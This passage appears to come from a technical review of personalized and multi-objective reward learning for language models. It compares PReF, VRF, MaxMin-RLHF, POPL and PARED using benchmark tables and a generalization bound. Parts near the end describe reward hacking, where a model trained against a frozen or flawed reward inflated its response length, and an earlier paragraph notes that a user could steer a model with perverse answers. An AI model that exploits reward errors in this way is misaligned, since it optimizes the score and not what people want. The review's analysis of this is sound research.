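All users share the base rewards φ, and only the weights λ differ between them. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) proposed the same design in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* at about the same time.

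PReF has to learn both the base rewards and the weights. Users' choices can be arranged in a table with a row for each user, a column for each pair of responses, and a 1 wherever the user picked the first response. If people differ only in how much they like formality and brevity, two underlying patterns explain every row. PReF roughly estimates such patterns with singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method. It then trains a neural network to compute the base rewards from the text, adjusting the network and the weights together to make everyone's answers as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. Without the rough estimate, results varied much more between repetitions.

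The base rewards may have no readable meaning, because many different sets fit the answers equally well. Suppose someone's weights are 0.8 on formality and 0.2 on brevity. If the learner had instead found "formality plus brevity" and "formality minus brevity", weights of 0.5 and 0.3 would give exactly the same total. In MORAL, by contrast, each learned reward belongs to a known expert. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label their base rewards by looking at the responses that scored highest and lowest on each. The labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", resembled traits they had built into their simulated users, but with real users there would be no list of traits to check the labels against.

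Factorization also removes one of MORAL's protections. MORAL bans negative weights, so its judge can't reward something that every expert avoids. PReF has to allow them, because training doesn't determine which end of a base reward is good. Someone who answers perversely could therefore steer the model towards responses that all the earlier raters disliked. Barreto and colleagues point out that hand-written features for agreed standards such as safety are easy to add. A designer could fix the weights on those features and let users change only the rest.

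### Inferring a new user's weights

Once the base rewards are fixed, finding a new user's weights is ordinary logistic regression, so the fit can't get stuck in a false optimum. For each question, PReF selects the pair of responses whose difference in reward is most uncertain given the user's answers so far.

Suppose the two base rewards are formality and brevity, and a user has answered 16 questions about pairs of responses that differ by 1 in formality and not at all in brevity. If the user was nearly equally likely to choose either response each time, the uncertainty about another such pair has fallen from 1 to about 0.45. The uncertainty about a pair that differs by 1 in brevity alone is still 1, so the next question should be about brevity. Two identical responses have an uncertainty of zero, so this rule avoids the flaw in volume removal. PReF then generates one response that scores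 high in the chosen direction and one that scores low.

PReF predicted users' preferences as well with 15 chosen questions as with more than 40 random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues say that 10 to 20 answers are enough, and Barreto and colleagues got good results with 30 answers to questions they did not select. These numbers are similar to the 25 queries MORAL used, but both language-model methods first need a large set of answers from other people to learn the base rewards.

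### Is a personal reward better than a shared one?

If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent prefer another, a model that can't tell the two groups apart will satisfy at most 51 per cent. Personal rewards could satisfy everyone, but in practice the gain depends on how well the learner can estimate each person's weights.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each compared 30 pairs of responses, and PReF used the first 15 answers to estimate that person's weights. In the other 15 pairs, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval: 57 to 77 per cent).

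This is better evidence than there is for MORAL, because real people both answered the questions and judged the results. But the study didn't include responses adapted to somebody else's weights, so the 67 per cent may partly reflect improvements that almost anyone would like, rather than personalization.

Barreto and colleagues used simulated raters so they could control how much the raters disagreed. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. The learner was not given these features and had to learn its own. After ten answers from a new user, it predicted about 70 per cent of that user's preferences. Adjusting only the last layer of an ordinary shared reward model did no better than leaving the model unchanged, which suggests that the features must be learned from answers labelled by rater. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same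 ten answers in their prompts, did no better than chance. Newer models might do better, and the test may not reflect real users, few of whom care about the number of adverbs.

They also prove a bound on the gap between a reward model's average error on its training answers and its error across the whole population. With m raters who give n answers each, a permitted failure probability of δ, and g = ln(2/δ), the gap is at most

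[g + √(g² + 18gm(V₁/n + V₂))] / (3m)

V₁ is how much the error varies within one person's answers, and V₂ is how much the average error varies between people. If V₁ is 0.04, V₂ is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the bound is 0.043 with 100 answers from each of 100 raters. Unlimited answers from the same 100 people would lower it only to 0.042, but a single answer from each of 10,000 people would lower it to 0.006. In practice, each rater has to answer more than once for the learner to estimate that rater's weights, but the result is a good reason to recruit more people before asking the same ones more questions.

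A more recent comparison is less favourable to factorization. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) tests PReF, a similar method called LoRe and the paper's own method, VRF. The table shows the percentage of preferences that each method predicted correctly in the most diverse setting of PersonalLLM, a benchmark with simulated users.

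| | Users in the training data | New users |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| PReF | 94.4 | 81.1 |
| LoRe | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| VRF | 95.6 | 95.1 |

PReF beat the shared reward for users it already knew but did much worse for new ones. The benchmark supplies a fixed set of answers from each user, so PReF probably couldn't choose its own questions. Lee and colleagues also had an interest in showing that VRF was better. Even so, the result shows that personal weights can work worse than a shared reward when the learner estimates them badly.

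VRF handles this by tracking its uncertainty, much as MORAL does with its posterior. An encoder turns each of a user's answers into an estimated location in a space of preferences, with a margin of error. VRF combines these locations, giving the more certain ones more influence, and bases the user's weights on how close the combined location is to each base reward's location. During training, pairs on which the base rewards disagree count for less if the user's weights are spread over several base rewards.

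On PRISM, a dataset of choices by real people, VRF correctly predicted 61.8 per cent of preferences and the shared reward 60.1 per cent. The average PRISM user had only 5.7 conversations, which left little to learn from. VRF's probabilities were much better calibrated, typically differing from the actual frequencies by about 3 percentage points, compared with 8 for the shared reward.

### One model for several groups

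When people have to share a model, personal weights don't determine what it should do. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the maximin rule. The learner sorts users into a fixed number of groups, much as SVSL-P does, but fits a separate reward model to each group. In each round of training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and improves the language model for that group, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

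The first experiment tested how well a single reward model predicts a minority's preferences. GPT-4 played users from two groups with conflicting tastes, and the reward model learned from all their answers. The table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted each group's preferences.

| Size of majority : minority | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
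| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the minority was outnumbered two to one, its score fell to about chance. At ten to one, its score was below chance.

They then trained Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on three pairs of groups. The score was how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's. MaxMin-RLHF scored 57.5, 54.5 and 55.6 per cent for the worse-off group in each pair, while a shared reward scored between 45 and 46 per cent for the minority when the other group was ten times as large. But MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned its rewards from groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is with a shared reward trained on equal groups, which scored 52.0, 53.7 and 52.6 per cent. The advantage of MaxMin-RLHF is then about 1 to 6 points, on a test of only 50 prompts.

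Maximin also has a problem here that weighted sums don't. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so they can't determine the zero point of each group's reward. If two groups' average rewards are 2 and 3, the first is worse off, but adding 2 to all of the first group's rewards fits the comparisons equally well and makes the second worse off. Someone has to choose a common starting point, for example by measuring each group's reward relative to what it gets from the original model.

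Maximin also doesn't guarantee a compromise in each response. It raises the lowest *average* reward of any group, so a model that pleases each group half the time can score higher than one that always gives a response both groups find tolerable, just as a coin toss between two lopsided policies can. *MPO* (2025) shows that maximin amounts to maximizing a weighted sum of the groups' rewards under the weights that make that sum lowest.

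Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, return a set of reward functions or policies instead of one compromise. "Hidden context" is Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for anything that affects people's answers but that the learner can't see, such as who is answering. The method, POPL, needs neither names nor the number of groups. It treats every single comparison as a separate objective and repeats these steps:

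1. Put the comparisons in a random order.
2. Keep only the candidates that agree with the first comparison, then only those that also agree with the second, and so on. If none agrees with a comparison, skip it.
3. Copy the survivor into the next generation, and go back to step 1 until the generation is full.
4. Change the new candidates slightly at random, and start again.

When two groups give contradictory answers, whichever comparison comes first decides the round, so over many rounds candidates that suit each group survive. In a small grid where some people wanted the agent to use the top door and others the bottom one, POPL found a policy for each group, while repeated training with a standard method found only one. On simulated robot arms, where one group wanted speed and the other wanted slow, safe movements, POPL also found a better single compromise.

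Random errors in the answers are a problem for this design. The proof that each group's best policy is Pareto-optimal assumes there are none. If 5 per cent of answers are errors, about one selection in 20 starts by favouring candidates that reproduce an error.

For language models, POPL learned rewards from comparisons that mixed two standards, helpfulness and harmlessness, without labels showing which applied. The test measured how often the learned reward favoured a harmful response to a prompt written to provoke one. A single reward did so 25.1 per cent of the time, and the average of POPL's rewards did so 17.6 per cent of the time. Scoring each response by the tenth percentile of POPL's rewards, which gives more weight to low scores, reduced this to 15.0 per cent. The best version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' earlier method, which learns a range of possible scores for each response,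 did better at 13.4 per cent and was also slightly more accurate about helpfulness.

A range of scores is enough for single responses but can be misleading over several steps. Suppose group 1 likes steps A and B, and group 2 likes only C. Group 1 likes both steps in the sequence AB and group 2 likes neither, while each group likes one step in BC. If the learner records only that half the people like each step, the two sequences look equally fair. POPL can distinguish them because each of its reward functions covers the whole sequence. This could matter for language models that carry out long tasks.

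### Learning from written answers

Developers normally use demonstrations to train language models through supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning because the model learns to copy them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains that IRL should generalize better than cloning, partly because cloning's worst-case error grows with the square of the number of steps. Researchers have tried several forms of IRL on language models since 2024, but it isn't part of the usual sequence of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on comparisons or automatic checks.

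Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) describe PARED, the closest counterpart to MORAL's first stage, in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. They learned one reward from answers written for adults and another from answers written for children. As in AIRL, each reward comes from a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrations from the model's own responses. This classifier uses only eight features, which cover length, the mix of topics, and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, so anyone can read what the reward depends on.

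The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each trained version of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to the original. All versions used the same 4,000 demonstrations.

| Training | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.0% |
| PARED only | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED with a frozen reward | 58.1% |

For both audiences, IRL extracted information from the demonstrations that copying had missed, but it didn't replace copying. A simpler method that treats each demonstration as the winner of a comparison reached 82.0 per cent after fine-tuning, and the confidence intervals overlap.

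The last row points to a risk for MORAL, which also freezes its learned rewards. The classifier had learned to score longer responses as more expert-like, even though the demonstrations averaged only 532 tokens. With the reward frozen, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the classifier rated the model's long answers as more expert-like than the experts' own. When the classifier kept learning from the model's latest responses, their length stayed near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features also solved the problem, and freezing the reward then made almost no difference.

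PARED doesn't test the rest of MORAL's approach. The model is told which audience it is writing for, so no single answer has to suit both adults and children, and PARED doesn't learn any weights. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations. The gains also varied between models. With Gemma 3, training directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores worked better than PARED.

### Several imperfect rewards at once

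Developers already train language models on combined rewards, though usually not with one reward per person. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the reasoning models QwQ and Kimi k1.5 both combined automatic checks of answers with learned reward models, and that Kimi k1.5 added a weighted reward for length. The paper describes the difficulty they share as keeping any one component from dominating. MORAL's normalization addresses the same problem of scale.

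Many current methods sample several responses to a prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. The learner can add the scores from different reward functions before or after normalizing them. The order matters, for example, when a helpfulness reward runs from 0 to 10, a safety reward runs from 0 to 1, and the two have equal weights.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Added, then normalized | Normalized, then added |
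|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | −1.39 | −0.34 |
| B | 4 | 1 | −0.28 | 0.55 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.55 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.34 |

Adding first makes the model most likely to imitate D, which is unsafe. Normalizing first favours B. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this second approach, called GDPO, as the scale-invariant alternative to a plain weighted sum. As with variance voting, one terrible response in the group makes the differences among the others almost vanish. GDPO can also magnify noise. In the experiments of *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), the harmlessness score was already 0.999 before training, so any remaining variation would have been of little use to the learner.

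*ORPG* (2026) keeps the rewards separate for longer, working out how each would change the model and reconciling the changes only at the end. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) adds up some learned rewards and turns others into constraints, so that a gain in helpfulness cannot make up for violating a safety limit. *One Model for All* (2026) gives a single model the user's preferences as an input, as PbMORL does, but treats them as target scores instead of multipliers. Taken literally, this penalizes a response for exceeding a target as well as for falling short of it.

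None of these methods corrects errors in the rewards themselves. Suppose two rewards are averaged with equal weight, and one of them scores any response containing some odd phrase 10 points too high. The combined score is then 5 points too high, even if the other reward rates the response poorly. Combining rewards averages out ordinary noise, but training favors responses that some reward overrates, and each extra reward adds more errors that training can exploit. Maximin helps somewhat, because inflating one group's score doesn't raise the lowest score if another group's is lower.

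Errors that the rewards share are harder to deal with. In PARED, both the adult and the child reward favoured length. Leaving aside interactions with other features, lengthening a response from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplied the estimated odds that an expert had written it by about 11 for adults and 8 for children. Because both rewards shared this preference, no weighting of them would have removed it, just as no weighting of MORAL's two experts rewarded its agent for breaking vases. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference* avoids learned preference models because of their scoring errors, and stops rewarding length at 150 words. Doing without learned models works for objectives that a rule or an existing classifier can measure, but much of what people disagree about, such as tone or tact, has no such rule.
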